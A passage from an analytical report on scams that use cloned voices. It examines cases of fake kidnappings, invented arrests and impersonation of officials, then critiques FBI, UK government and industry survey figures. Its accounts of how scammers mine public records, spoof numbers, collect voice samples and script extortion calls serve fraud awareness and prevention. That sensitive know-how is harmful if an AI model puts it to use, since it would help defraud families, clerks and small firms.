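The auditor then ordered two employees to repay $5,000. The Ohio Auditor of State had demanded repayment of money lost to phishing only once before. Faber has said he will hold fiscal officers personally responsible if they do not take proper precautions. "You're gambling with your own money," he told News 5 Cleveland. Insurance covered the West Geauga theft and several others, but insurers respond to such losses by raising premiums, which taxpayers pay.

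New Mexico's Office of the State Auditor wrote in a 2024 advisory that the school districts and local governments reporting these losses are often in small, rural communities. This does not show that small public bodies face a higher risk, because in a state where most local governments are small, most victims would be small even if criminals chose their targets at random.

### Public records as raw material

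The law requires local governments to publish much of the kind of information that a criminal targeting a company would have to hijack a mailbox to get. A planning agenda can give the applicant's name, the address, the case number, the official in charge and the hearing date. Planning Magazine found that false invoices often arrive within hours or days of a public meeting or a website posting, when the applicant is expecting to hear from the city.

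Other public records help scammers in the same way. Steinberger told Wilson that scammers use arrest records to find families with a relative in jail, then look up phone numbers to learn names, addresses and spouses. A caller who knows about a real arrest does not need as convincing a voice. Contract awards and council minutes can help with supplier fraud by showing which company is working on a project and roughly how much the town will pay it. Faber described scammers who know "a little information" about a supplier awaiting payment.

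Some details may come from non-public sources, and Miami police are investigating whether someone broke into the city's databases or email accounts. Still, the mistakes in some emails suggest an outsider. David Genova, a developer in Montclair, New Jersey, received a demand for a wire transfer after he had already paid his application fees, and Rochon's invoice used the wrong amount and the wrong payment method. Someone reading only the agenda could easily make such errors, while access to the city's internal payment records should have prevented them.

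Criminals can use published contact lists to find people to call and numbers to spoof. The Tennessee caller displayed the sheriff's real dispatch number, and the scammers in Wake County collected deputies' voices by phoning them. Contact lists from stolen accounts are more useful because they also show who already trusts whom, which is why the impostors in the FBI's notices tried to obtain them.

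Recorded council meetings are an obvious source of voice samples. Current voice-cloning systems work well with 4 to 30 seconds of clear speech, and a single agenda item can contain more than that, with the speaker's name on the screen. But no clone in the cases here has been traced to a meeting video. The Wake County calls are the only ones for which an official has described how scammers collected the audio, and those scammers did not need a public recording. Taking meetings offline would deprive the public of a valuable record and might not stop the calls.

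Phillip Harmon, a data privacy lawyer quoted by Planning Magazine, says that withholding planning data would solve the problem, but that departments with a duty of transparency cannot do so. Minneapolis instead now tells people, before they apply for a permit, who will contact them and how they will pay. Applicants who receive an invoice requesting a wire transfer therefore already know that the city does not accept wire transfers.

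## Cases against families and small businesses

Callers who target families usually invent a kidnapping or an arrest. The victim hears a few frightened words in what seems to be a relative's voice, and then a stranger does most of the talking. Callers who target small businesses pose as a boss, official or business partner who needs a payment. In nearly all of these cases, the only evidence of a voice clone is that the victim recognized the voice.

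### A false kidnapping in California

On the morning of May 14, 2026, Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, answered a call from a number she did not know. Over the next five and a half hours, she and her husband sent $5,400 to Mexico to free a daughter they believed was being held captive, but who was safe at work. She describes the call in *The Worst Day of My Life* (2026), her written testimony to a US Senate committee.

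A man told Del Mastro that he had her daughter and asked whether she had panic attacks. Del Mastro then heard crying and apologies in what she took to be her daughter Sarah's voice. The man said that Sarah had witnessed a cocaine deal and that his boss, a cartel leader, wanted $20,000 for her. He ordered Del Mastro to keep her phone charged, saying she would never see Sarah again if they lost touch. He could hear over the open line whether she spoke to anyone, and he forbade her to talk in the stores she sent the money from.

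She sent $2,000 from a Walmart. The man claimed the transfer had gone wrong and she had to repeat it, then settled for another $500 from a second account. When she locked her keys in her car, she called her husband, Paul Cicco, to pick her up, and the man began giving him orders too. Cicco sent $1,700. About four hours into the call, they heard Sarah's voice again, saying she was sorry and loved her mother. A harsher man, whom Del Mastro calls "the enforcer", then threatened the family. The callers asked for $2,000 more and accepted the $1,200 the couple had.

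They said they had released Sarah at the entrance of a Walmart. Del Mastro could not find her there, so she phoned Sarah, who answered from work.

A second person often stops a fraud, but Cicco heard the same threats on the same call and sent more than half of the money. The loss was permanent because someone in Mexico could collect the money in cash within ten minutes, which left no bank transfer to freeze.

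A mother in Billings, Montana, received a similar call. The television station KPAX reports that a man on the line asked how much money she had and told her it was now his. He sent her to a Mexican grocery store to wire several hundred dollars to Mexico, then told her to throw away the receipt. As she drove, she heard what she took for her daughter's voice in the background.

### A son's invented arrest in Los Angeles

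Scammers who fake an arrest need fewer threats, because the victim believes that paying is the lawful way to help. ABC7 News' *Fraudsters use voice-cloning AI to scam man out of $25,000* (2024) describes a Los Angeles father, identified only as Anthony, who got a short call from someone he believed was his son. The caller said he had hit a pregnant woman with his car.

A man claiming to be a lawyer named Michael Roberts phoned next. He told Anthony that his son would spend 45 days in jail unless $9,200 in bail was paid. Anthony called his son and reached voicemail, which he took as a sign that his son really was in custody. He withdrew the cash and avoided questions at the bank by saying it was for solar panels. His daughter called Roberts for instructions, and he said an Uber would collect the money. She and her father checked the car's license plate and the driver before she handed over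 the envelope of cash.

A second fake lawyer, Mark Cohen, then called to say that the pregnant woman had died and that bail had risen by $15,800. The family paid that the same way. The daughter searched the internet and realized what had happened only after things calmed down.

The family tried to check the story, but their checks could not show that it was false. The Uber was real, and police say drivers in these cases usually don't know they are carrying money for criminals. The unanswered call did not show where the son was. As in the New York indictment, a fake lawyer did most of the talking, so the "son" had to be convincing only for a short conversation. The second lawyer then gave the family a reason to pay again.

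Other criminals have used almost the same script for years. In Philadelphia, Gary Schildhorn heard what sounded like his son, crying and saying he had injured a pregnant woman, then spoke to a fake lawyer and a fake court clerk, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020). Schildhorn had been a business lawyer for more than 30 years but still nearly wired $9,000. FOX 26's *71-year-old Houstonian loses $15K to AI voice cloning scam* describes a similar call, in which the son had supposedly hit a pregnant woman and a second caller followed up. Sharon Brightwell of Florida also lost $15,000 after a sobbing "daughter" and a fake attorney told her a version of the story, according to Malwarebytes' *‘Car crash victim’ calls mother for help and $15K bail money* (2025).

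Victims in Houston and Florida believed that AI had copied their children's voices. The Los Angeles Times' *Scammers exploit bitcoin ATMs* describes a scam that used the same story, with a pregnant woman, a fake lawyer and a fake clerk, but it identifies the first caller only as a man pretending to be the victim's son. The script can evidently work with an ordinary impostor, so its success in Los Angeles is weak evidence that the criminals there used a voice clone.

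### Police reports from Kansas and North Carolina

In September 2025, a woman in Lawrence, Kansas, told emergency dispatchers that a man was holding a gun to her mother's head and demanding money. The City of Lawrence's *AI Voice Cloning Scams Hit Lawrence* (2025) reports that she had received a call that displayed her mother's number and had heard her mother's voice in the background. Her brother got the same call, and their mother was not answering her phone.

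Officers used a location-sharing app to trace the phone to the mother's workplace. As they prepared to surround the building, the phone moved, and they found her car on the road with a man in it. They stopped it as they would a car carrying armed suspects, which in Lawrence means drawing weapons and handcuffing the people inside. The man was an acquaintance the mother had been driving to pick up his car.

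The city's account mentions no payment, but the call could have led to someone's death. The case also shows a weakness in location sharing, which Del Mastro's family adopted after their own ordeal. The app correctly showed where the phone was, but an innocent drive looked like a getaway because the app could not show whether anyone was holding the phone's owner captive.

In a case from Avery County, North Carolina, the criminals seem to have done more research. Watauga Online's *Avery County Sheriff Warns of AI Voice Cloning Scam Targeting Families* (2026) says the caller sounded like the victim's son and knew his background and the schools he had attended. Someone who had looked up the son could also have found a recording of him, which makes a voice clone more plausible than in a random call. However, school names are easy to find without finding a recording.

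### The mayor's name in Bacolod

At about 3:55 a.m. on August 24, 2026, a man posing as Mayor Greg Gasataya persuaded a supermarket cashier in Bacolod, Philippines, to send him 9,900 pesos, less than US$200. Negros Now Daily's *Gasataya orders crackdown after impersonation scam* reports that he first booked two rooms at a nearby hotel for guests and uniformed personnel. He then asked to speak to the hotel's security guard, told the guard his own bank accounts were temporarily unavailable, and asked where he could find a mobile payment service.

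The guard referred him to a terminal at 24H Supermart. The cashier was a working student who had started two weeks earlier. The man ordered food for his supposed guests, then told her to transfer money to his account and promised to repay it when he arrived. She made two transfers. People suspect a voice clone only because the victims later said he had sounded exactly like the mayor.

The most detailed analysis is *A Caller With the Mayor's Voice Moved ₱9,900 at 3:55 a.m.*, by Sukrit Bhatia of DuckDuckGoose. Bhatia argues that the fraud would have worked without the fake voice because the guard's referral made the caller seem genuine, the hour made it hard to consult a manager, the cashier was new, and the sum was small enough to avoid attention. This is a surprising argument from an employee of a company that sells deepfake detection, which gives it some credibility.

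However, Bhatia's main evidence for it is wrong. He writes that the same false identity "worked" on a Bacolod restaurant in September 2025, although nobody claimed then that the caller sounded like Gasataya. The caller ordered food for a visiting beauty queen and asked the owner to send money for a separate fast-food order. But Negros Now Daily's *Gasataya warns public of scam using his name* reports that the owner became suspicious and contacted a city employee, who confirmed that it was a scam. Jopson's *Gasataya warns public against scammers using his name* gives the same account. Even Bhatia's source, Visayan Daily Star's *Gasataya warns of scam using his name*, describes only an attempt.

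An impostor had also used Gasataya's name when he was a member of Congress. According to *Bacolod lawmaker warns public against smear campaign*, a caller tried to book a resort for a meeting of 30 to 35 people, and the staff checked with a city councilor. In both earlier cases the business asked someone who knew Gasataya and the deception failed, but a new cashier at four in the morning would have struggled to find such a person.

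The cases differ too much to support the reverse of Bhatia's argument, that the fraud succeeded in 2026 because the voice had improved. The restaurant caller dealt with an owner, who had more authority to refuse than a student in her second week. Bhatia treats the voice and the guard's referral as separate causes, but the guard may have helped because he thought he recognized the mayor, in which case the voice mattered before the cashier heard it.

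### Small firms and the voices they know

An employee is more likely to know a boss's voice than a mayor's. In February 2025, an employee of Sugar and Dice, a game and coffee shop in Havre, Montana, got a call on his personal phone that seemed to come from the owner, Kevin Zorn. AI Incident Database's *Sugar and Dice targeted by complex scam involving AI “Deepfake” voice replication* (2025) reproduces a local report in which Zorn says that the employee's phone displayed Zorn's number and that the voice sounded like his. The voice mentioned a warrant and told the employee to follow the callers' instructions. The shop lost money and disclosed its bank details. The database's page on the owner, *Kevin Zorn*, describes the voice cloning as reported rather than proved.

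The evidence for a voice clone is about as strong in the Havre case as in any case here. The employee knew Zorn's ordinary speaking voice, and the caller used it to give instructions rather than sob a few words. Someone had also matched the owner's number to the employee's, which takes some preparation. But Zorn was not on the call, so his account depends on what the employee told him.

A much larger loss came to light in the Swiss canton of Schwyz in January 2026. Biometric Update's *Deepfake voice fraud dupes Swiss businessman into transferring millions* describes an entrepreneur who sent several million francs to an account in Asia after a series of calls over two weeks with someone posing as his business partner. BACS, the Swiss federal cybersecurity office, also attributes the imitation to AI. A human mimic would struggle to sustain the imitation over repeated calls if the entrepreneur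 knew his partner well, so live voice conversion is a reasonable explanation. The company may not have been small by headcount, but its owner could send millions without anyone else's approval, and many small firms have the same weakness.

The sums can also be small. A column in The Freeman (2025), a Philippine newspaper, mentions a hospital supplier in Metro Manila who was deceived by an imitation of the hospital's director. The impostor asked for an advance of 10,000 pesos for earthquake relief. The column covers the case in one sentence and states the use of AI as fact, so the case illustrates a plausible pretext but offers little evidence about cloning.

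Impersonators can also use a small clinic's identity. Del Mastro and David Amron, the founder of a Los Angeles clinic, both testified at the Senate Special Committee on Aging's hearing *The AI Deception Machine* (2026). Retirement Living's *Senate hearing exposes growing threat of AI-assisted fraud targeting seniors* reports that the hearing covered deepfake advertisements that used a doctor's likeness. Analysts can examine the file of such an advertisement, whereas most phone calls leave no record beyond the victim's memory.

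### Mistaken voices before cheap cloning

A victim's memory of a voice is a poor guide to whether it was cloned, because parents mistook strangers for their children before criminals had cheap cloning software. In AARP's *Scammers Use Fear in Virtual Extortion Scams*, a 2020 podcast episode, Kathie Gross of Orange County, California, recalls answering her phone and immediately hearing her 13-year-old daughter, Jordan. The caller said that someone had taken her and that she was in a windowless van. When Gross asked where she was, the caller said she thought she was on the freeway.

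Then a man came on the line and said, "We have him." The wrong pronoun made Gross suspicious enough to hang up and call the school. Staff could not find Jordan at first because she had stayed behind in another class, and the school went into lockdown before someone found her.

The man's mistake is also good evidence that the voice was not cloned. A criminal who had collected recordings of Jordan would have known that she was a girl. Gross almost certainly heard a live stranger who could sound like a frightened child. Gross later explained that an upset call did not surprise her because Jordan had been having trouble at school.

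Del Mastro may have had a similar expectation. If the man asked about panic attacks first, as she testified, she was already imagining a panicking daughter when the crying began. In her account in *Bay Area mom out thousands after scammers use AI* (Quigley, 2026), he said only that there was someone she needed to talk to. This small difference affects how reliable her recognition of the voice is. Crying also disguises a voice, and a few words of apology give a parent little to compare.

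Victims' certainty is also unreliable evidence that a voice was cloned. Suppose a group plays the same recording of a sobbing young woman to a thousand parents. Most have no daughter, or have one who sounds different, and hang up. A few hear a voice close to their own daughter's, pay, and speak to reporters. They would all say that the voice was exactly right, even though the group had not cloned anyone's voice.

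Some callers don't imitate the relative. The AARP episode also describes a father who got a call from his adult son's number and heard a stranger threaten to kill the son. The family bought several prepaid cards and read the numbers to the caller before going to the son's house, where they found him cooking dinner.

None of this makes cloning unlikely in 2026. A criminal can prepare two short clips in advance, which is all the Del Mastro call needed. But she would remember the call the same way whether she had heard a clone or a good actress.

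### What could prove that a caller used a clone

News reports and databases tend to omit the uncertainty about whether a voice was cloned. Leib (2026), in *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice*, keeps the word "suspected" in the headline. But the OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Used in Fake Kidnapping Scam Leads to Financial Loss* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, calls it "a clear case", and the site marks the summary as AI-generated. A count of such entries partly measures how often victims recognized a voice. It also misses clones that victims never suspected, as Arshad notes in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (2026).

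Better evidence would have to come from the call itself or from the person who made it.

| Evidence | What it would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's recognition of the voice | The voice was close enough to persuade that person | Whether the speaker was a clone, a mimic or a stranger |
| Recording or voicemail | Possible traces of generated speech | Compression on the phone line may have hidden the traces |
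| Cloning software or a voice model on a suspect's device | The suspect could have cloned the voice | Whether the suspect used it on this call |
| Saved audio containing the words the victim heard | A direct link between the clone and the call | Little, if the file predates the call |
| A cloning service's account records | Who uploaded the relative's voice, and when | Nothing about criminals who run private software |

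Victims usually can't supply a recording, because they don't expect the call and phone companies don't keep the audio. Bhatia notes that nobody has reported a recording from Bacolod. A Philippine preservation order can't recover speech that nobody recorded. The most promising route left is to search the caller's devices, but police must identify the caller first.

The details of a call can still rule out some explanations. Bhatia suggests that the Bacolod caller might have replayed genuine recordings of the mayor, but the caller booked hotel rooms, ordered food and haggled with a cashier. That required live replies, so the caller must have used either a system that could respond quickly or an ordinary human voice. In a kidnapping call, by contrast, a prepared clip is enough, so investigators would want to know whether the "daughter" answered any questions or only said things that could have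 been recorded in advance.

Recovering the money does not depend on establishing whether the caller used AI. A 2024 Philippine law lets a payment company hold disputed funds for up to 30 days if it has reason to suspect social engineering. Investigators can also subpoena the registration record for the caller's SIM card. The phone company must keep the data linking that card to the August call for six months, until about late February 2027. As of September 2, Bhatia had found no report of an arrest or recovered money.

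## Complaint figures and surveys

Case reports can show how criminals carry out AI impersonation attacks, but not how often. Complaint counts and surveys give a better idea of frequency. Complaint counts depend on victims recognizing the use of AI and reporting it, while survey results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In both, confirmed attacks on employees and families are a small part of reported fraud, and the number of attacks that victims never recognized is unknown.

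### The FBI's first count of AI-related complaints

In 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 22,364 complaints that it labeled AI-related, with losses of about $893 million. These made up roughly 2% of the year's million complaints and 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses. According to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, no earlier IC3 report had a section on AI, so these figures can't be compared with previous years.

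Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the losses, or 71%. The FBI says investment scammers use AI-generated videos of celebrities and chief executives as endorsements, and AI-written messages to court thousands of people at once. The videos imitate real people, but their victims are strangers who follow an advertisement or join a chat group, so they are weak evidence about attacks such as a call to a treasurer that imitates the mayor's voice.

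The crime types closest to those calls are much smaller.

| Crime type, 2025 | AI-related complaints | All complaints | AI-related losses | All losses | AI share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 72,984 | $632.0 million | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 24,768 | $30.3 million | $3.05 billion | 1.0% |
| Confidence and romance (includes distress scams) | 626 | 23,159 | $19.0 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
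| Government impersonation | 260 | 32,424 | $7.1 million | $798 million | 0.9% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 89,129 | $2.9 million | $122 million | 2.4% |
| All crime types | 22,364 | 1,008,597 | $893.3 million | $20.88 billion | 4.3% |

Only 135 complaints of business email compromise mentioned AI, about one in 180. Their average loss was about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for business email compromise as a whole. AI may help criminals steal larger sums, or companies that lose more may investigate harder and so discover that the criminals used AI. With so few complaints, a few large thefts could also explain the gap, since three of $5 million each would be enough to produce all of it.

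The only figure the FBI gives for distress scams is losses of "over $5 million". If every family had lost $25,000, as the father in Los Angeles did, that would be about 200 families. The figure appears in the report's AI section, next to a description of voice cloning, but the FBI does not say that every case involved AI.

The $5 million probably leaves out losses from some false emergencies. IC3 gives each complaint only one crime type, and its definition of extortion includes threats of physical harm and of criminal prosecution. An analyst could file a fake kidnapping like the Del Mastro call under extortion, and a call about missed jury duty under either extortion or government impersonation. But adding all AI-related extortion would only raise the total for families to about $8 million. Much of that category probably doesn't involve relatives in danger, since IC3 received more than 75,000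 reports of sextortion in 2025.

Summaries of the FBI's figures can make losses to scams using cloned relatives' voices seem far larger than this. AARP, the American organization for older people, describes the $893 million as including voice cloning for "family in distress" calls and deepfakes in investment schemes, then adds that older adults lost $352 million of it. That amount covers all the AI-related losses reported by people aged 60 and over, but a reader could easily take it for losses to distress calls alone. Reported losses to distress scams, across all ages, equal less than 2% of the $352 million.

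### How a complaint gets the AI label

IC3 labels a complaint AI-related if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence (AI)". Nobody has to examine a recording or find cloning software. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that analysts applied the label only when the complainant mentioned AI directly.

IC3 could therefore classify the same fraud differently depending on how the victim describes it. If a bookkeeper reports only that someone pretending to be her boss phoned and asked for a wire transfer, IC3 counts an ordinary business email compromise, but if she adds that the caller must have used AI to copy her boss's voice, IC3 counts an AI-related one. In either case, the caller may or may not have used a voice clone.

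This rule misses victims who never suspect AI, and more convincing clones give them less reason to suspect it. If voice cloning improves faster than public awareness of it grows, the count could fall even as attacks increase.

The count also leaves out an unknown number of victims who never report to the FBI, as CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026) notes. In a British government survey, only 40% of businesses that had identified a cyber breach or attack reported the most disruptive one to anyone outside the organization. Most of those incidents cost nothing, so the reporting rate is probably higher for serious thefts.

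The label can also produce false positives, because some victims wrongly guess that a voice was cloned. Parents can easily make this mistake when a stranger sobs down the phone. News coverage of voice cloning probably makes it more common.

A scammer can also mention AI as bait. Someone who pays for a nonexistent AI trading program will refer to AI in the complaint, even if the scammer wrote every message by hand. So will a customer who pays for an AI subscription and never receives it, which may explain some of the 609 AI-related complaints about goods or payments that never arrived. Such complaints probably inflate the investment figure most. They should have less effect on the figure for business email compromise, where the impostor has no reason to advertise AI.

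Finally, IC3 counts the victim's whole loss even if AI made only a small contribution. A million-dollar loss adds the same amount to the total whether the criminal used a chatbot to correct the grammar of one email or cloned a chief executive's voice for a week of calls.

### Claims that the true figure must be higher

Victims linked $632 million in investment losses to AI, while total investment losses exceeded $8 billion. The FBI argues that this gap shows that many victims don't realize how far AI may be involved, and so that AI-related losses are undercounted. But the gap would be just as wide if most investment scammers did not use AI. It is plausible that many do, since AI makes fluent messages easy to write, but evidence would have to come from the scammers' own devices and accounts.

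Some press coverage goes further than the FBI. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) describes the $893 million as "a floor, not a ceiling", which would be right only if no complaints were wrongly labeled as AI-related. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* describes the $632 million as "confirmed" to be AI-assisted fraud. The FBI makes the much weaker claim that these complaints had a "reported AI-nexus".

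The crime types listed in the AI section of the FBI's report add up to 13,496 complaints and $798.6 million, which leaves 8,868 complaints and about $95 million without a listed type. Two tables also give different counts of complaints involving both AI and cryptocurrency, with 7,623 in the AI section and 8,712 in the cryptocurrency section. The report's appendices on definitions and data do not explain either difference.

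Some of the missing $95 million may be losses from business email compromise. Even if all of it were, which is very unlikely, AI-related cases would make up only about 4% of business email compromise losses. The gap is therefore too small to change the basic result that few of the companies that complained to the FBI mentioned AI.

### One alleged ring and a national total

The FBI's count looks far too low at first when compared with the New York indictment. Prosecutors allege that one ring stole more than $129 million between July 2024 and February 2026. Spread evenly over those 20 months, that is about $77 million a year, or two and a half times the $30.3 million that IC3 recorded for all AI-related business email compromise in 2025.

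The ring allegedly stole more than the FBI's AI figure for the whole country. If the allegations are accurate, much of that money is missing from the figure, most likely because companies reported the thefts without mentioning AI or did not report them to IC3 at all. Other criminals presumably used the same methods in 2025, which would make the shortfall larger.

The comparison is suggestive but not proof, because the two figures cover different victims and periods. The largest loss that prosecutors listed, $11.6 million, was at a British company. IC3 accepts complaints from abroad, but people outside the United States have less reason to use it. In 2025 it received 4,106 complaints about all types of crime from the United Kingdom. Singapore, where a deepfake video meeting deceived a finance director in March 2025, is not among the 20 foreign countries with the most complaints.

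The five American victims on the prosecutors' list lost about $20.4 million in total. That is less than the FBI's $30.3 million, even if all five thefts took place in 2025 and every company mentioned AI. The apparent contradiction therefore depends on the other $97 million, much of which could have come from foreign companies or from thefts in late 2024 or early 2026.

Companies may also have gone straight to an FBI field office or to prosecutors. The FBI warns that its ransomware figures leave out cases that victims reported directly to field offices, and the same could happen with a multimillion-dollar wire fraud. Some of the ring's thefts may not belong in a count of AI cases, since an email and someone posing as a lawyer could have deceived some employees without AI.

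Undercounting is still the most reasonable interpretation, because a complaint counts only if it mentions AI, and a finance employee has no easy way to tell that a voice is synthetic. But the comparison doesn't show how large the undercount is, so any claim based on it that the real figure is three or ten times higher is a guess.

### Totals that do not depend on the label

Totals for a whole crime type avoid the labeling problem because IC3 counts a theft whether or not the victim suspected AI. If voice cloning gave criminals a large new source of income, those totals should eventually rise.

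Reported losses to business email compromise were $2.95 billion in 2023, $2.77 billion in 2024 and $3.05 billion in 2025. They rose 10% in the last year but only 3% over two years, a small increase for a period when voice cloning became better and easier to use. Complaints rose more, from about 21,400 in 2024 to 24,800 in 2025. These figures are hard to reconcile with a sudden wave of thefts using cloned executives' voices. They are compatible with criminals adding voice clones to frauds they would have attempted anyway, in which case AI use could be common without changing total losses much.

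Government impersonation complaints grew far faster, from 17,367 in 2024 to 32,424 in 2025, and losses rose from $406 million to $798 million. This category includes callers who pose as sheriff's deputies and messages that seem to come from senior officials, so it may contain many of the attacks that local officials worry about. But fewer than 1% of the complaints mentioned AI, and scammers can spoof a phone number and threaten arrest without cloning anyone's voice. So while the increase is good evidence that scammers are impersonating officials more often, it is weak evidence that AI is the reason.

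### British figures on impersonation

The British government commissions a survey of organizations every year, so it does not have to rely on complaints from victims. For the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2026), the research company Ipsos surveyed 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025. The sample is meant to represent British businesses of all sizes, including the very small ones, which are the majority.

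In the previous 12 months, 12% of businesses and 7% of charities had noticed people impersonating them or their staff "in emails or online". The rate was 38% among medium businesses (50 to 249 employees) and 47% among large ones (250 or more). Among businesses that had experienced any breach or attack, 31% of large ones named impersonation as the most disruptive type, compared with 18% of small businesses (10 to 49 employees) and 11% of micro businesses (fewer than 10).

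Larger organizations have more staff to impersonate, but also more people and software to detect impostors. DSIT says the lower rates of attack in smaller organizations may partly reflect poorer detection and reporting. The survey therefore can't distinguish how often criminals target small firms from how often those firms notice.

The survey's wording also fits AI impersonation attacks poorly. A phone call in a cloned voice is neither an email nor clearly "online", so some businesses would leave it out. A fake website that uses the company's name to deceive its customers would count, although no employee spoke to an impostor. None of the survey's attack categories separates attacks that used AI from those that did not.

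Subject to those limits, the share of businesses reporting impersonation fell from 17% in the 2023/2024 survey to 12%, with significant decreases among businesses of every size. The share of charities fell from 12% to 7%. Criminals may have moved from email to the phone, or become harder to notice, but the decline in a large official survey is still evidence against the claim that AI has caused a surge in impersonation.

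In this research, concern about AI is much more common than confirmed cases. Most of the organizations that researchers interviewed at length were not explicitly aware of AI in attempted attacks, but they assumed that criminals were using it, for instance to write phishing emails. The law firm Slaughter and May, summarizing the previous year's survey, reports that respondents were particularly worried about AI-powered impersonation. One large travel company described a vishing attack that nearly cost it half a million pounds, after criminals had spent 12 months researching the person they targeted. The quoted account does not mention a cloned voice.

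Far more organizations notice an attack than lose money to one. About 3% of businesses, or roughly 43,000 nationally, had been victims of fraud resulting from a cyber breach or attack. The median cost was £110, and the most expensive tenth of cases cost £12,000 or more. Only 73 businesses in the sample had experienced such fraud, so the national estimates have a wide margin of error, and a survey of this size would rarely include a multimillion-pound theft.

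Impersonation is also missing from the list of attacks that led to the fraud, which includes phishing, hacked bank accounts and stolen email accounts. A business that paid a caller posing as its director might have reported the theft as phishing or left it out of the survey.

Heaton cites banking figures from UK Finance that show £3.3 million in chief executive fraud over half a year. That total includes cases in which the criminal used only email, so the reported cost of cloned chief executives must be lower. Like the FBI's count, the total leaves out fraud that companies never reported.

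### What finance professionals report

The Association for Financial Professionals (AFP), an American body for corporate finance staff, surveyed 465 professionals in January 2026 about fraud in 2025. AFP (2026) reports that 76% of their organizations had experienced attempted or actual payments fraud. Of those organizations, 7% named a deepfake attempt as a source, while 70% named business email compromise or other fraudulent email.

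If every participant answered, that 7% represents about 25 organizations, or 5% of the whole sample. The rate was 5% among organizations with annual revenue under $1 billion, 8% among larger ones, and 13% among large organizations with more than 100 payment accounts. With so few cases, a handful of different answers could change any of these percentages noticeably.

The question probably also counted some calls that did not involve AI. AFP gave voice or video swapping, "deep voice" technology and vishing as examples of a deepfake attempt. Vishing doesn't require AI, so a participant who had received a call from an ordinary impostor could reasonably have chosen this answer.

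The same survey's figures for phone fraud differ widely depending on the question. When AFP listed possible sources of fraud, 8% of affected organizations chose fraudulent live phone calls. When it asked about types of attack, 30% said that fraudulent phone calls had targeted them. Some of the 30% may have received a call that staff ignored, and so not considered it a source of payments fraud. A journalist could accurately report either figure as the share of organizations facing phone fraud.

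AFP's figures on losses cover every kind of payments fraud.

| Payments fraud in 2025 | Revenue under $1 billion | Revenue of $1 billion or more |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced an attempted or actual attack | 67% | 81% |
| Lost money, among those attacked | 48% | 66% |
| Recovered none of the lost funds | 24% | 19% |
| Recovered some, but less than 10% | 24% | 12% |

AFP concludes that smaller organizations are "far more likely" to absorb the full loss when a fraud succeeds. The shares of smaller and larger organizations that recovered nothing differ by only five percentage points, which hardly supports that wording. The claim looks stronger if near-total losses are included, since 48% of the smaller organizations recovered less than a tenth of their money, compared with 31% of the larger ones.

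"Smaller" here means revenue under $1 billion. A company with $500 million in revenue will usually have a finance department and often a security team, so it has little in common with a village office or a family firm. Even the left-hand column therefore provides almost no information about small organizations without security staff.

The table also cannot show how often deepfakes succeed. Fraudsters targeted checks more than any other payment method, hitting 58% of organizations, and stealing a check is a very different crime from faking a video call. Assuming that half of the 7% that reported a deepfake attempt lost money would mean applying the success rate of check fraud to voice clones.

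AFP's *From BEC to Deepfakes, Payments Fraud Is Only Getting More Sophisticated* (2026), a later article about the same survey, gives a slightly different result: 6% of respondents reported a confirmed deepfake incident, and 40% were unsure whether they had experienced one. Taken at face value, these figures put the true share of respondents who had experienced an incident between 6% and 46%. The share could fall outside that range because some respondents who answered "no" may have missed a deepfake, and some confirmed incidents may not have involved one.

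The more informative result is that two in five respondents could not say whether a deepfake had been used against their organization, even though they work with payments for a living. There is little reason to expect people who complain to the FBI to be much better at recognizing deepfakes.

The article also shows how loosely people use the word "deepfake". A former treasurer describes someone who "deepfaked" a wire request on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but doesn't make clear whether the request included audio or video. The article cites the FBI for its claim that Americans lose roughly $30 billion a year to business email compromise, but the FBI's figure is $3.05 billion, about a tenth of that.

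### Encountering a deepfake and losing money to one

Security vendors' surveys often report much higher rates of deepfake attacks than AFP's 7%, partly because "encountered", "been targeted by" and "lost money to" describe very different events that are easily confused in headlines.

In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, 60 have an employee who has seen a deepfake video of a celebrity online. Ten have received a call or message that someone suspected was a deepfake, and two have sent money after one. One of those two got the money back. A survey of these companies could report that 60% have encountered deepfakes, 10% have been targeted, 2% have paid, or 1% have suffered a lasting loss. All four results would be accurate, but only the last two would help an owner estimate what the fraud is likely to cost.

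Some surveys don't measure attacks. The most prominent figure in SAS's *Study*, headlined "Deepfake fraud surges", is that only 7% of anti-fraud professionals consider their organizations more than moderately prepared for AI-fueled fraud. SAS, which sells fraud-detection software, carried out the research with the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners. The professionals may well be right about their employers, but their answers measure confidence, and an organization can be unprepared for a fraud that nobody has attempted against it. This 7% is unrelated to AFP's 7%, which is the share of organizations reporting an attempt.

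Who takes part in a survey matters as much as what it asks. The technical report for the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* lists common weaknesses in other cyber surveys. Some leave out small organizations without a specialist, some sample several countries and so include few British organizations, and some recruit only online. The first weakness is the most serious for this report, because a survey of security managers excludes every organization without one.

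Academic research can have a similar limit. Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026), in *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, collected 569 incidents from sources including AI incident databases and IC3, along with reports from 1,067 people in the United States. They wanted to classify the harms of synthetic voices and identified 82 distinct risks, from fraud to the unpaid use of actors' voices. For that purpose it made sense to include voice actors, internet personalities and people in politics, whose voices are easy to find online, but it means the number of incidents is not a reliable measure of how often a clerk or a shop owner will get a fake call.

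A survey could settle more of this by asking organizations of every size whether anyone had sent money or given up access after a call or video meeting with an impostor, and how much they recovered. It would ask separately why they thought the impostor used AI. A firm that lost $20,000 to a caller who sounded like its owner would then count as a victim even if it could not identify the technology, and readers could see how many reports of AI were based on a recording rather than a guess.

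## Tests of whether people and software can recognize a cloned voice

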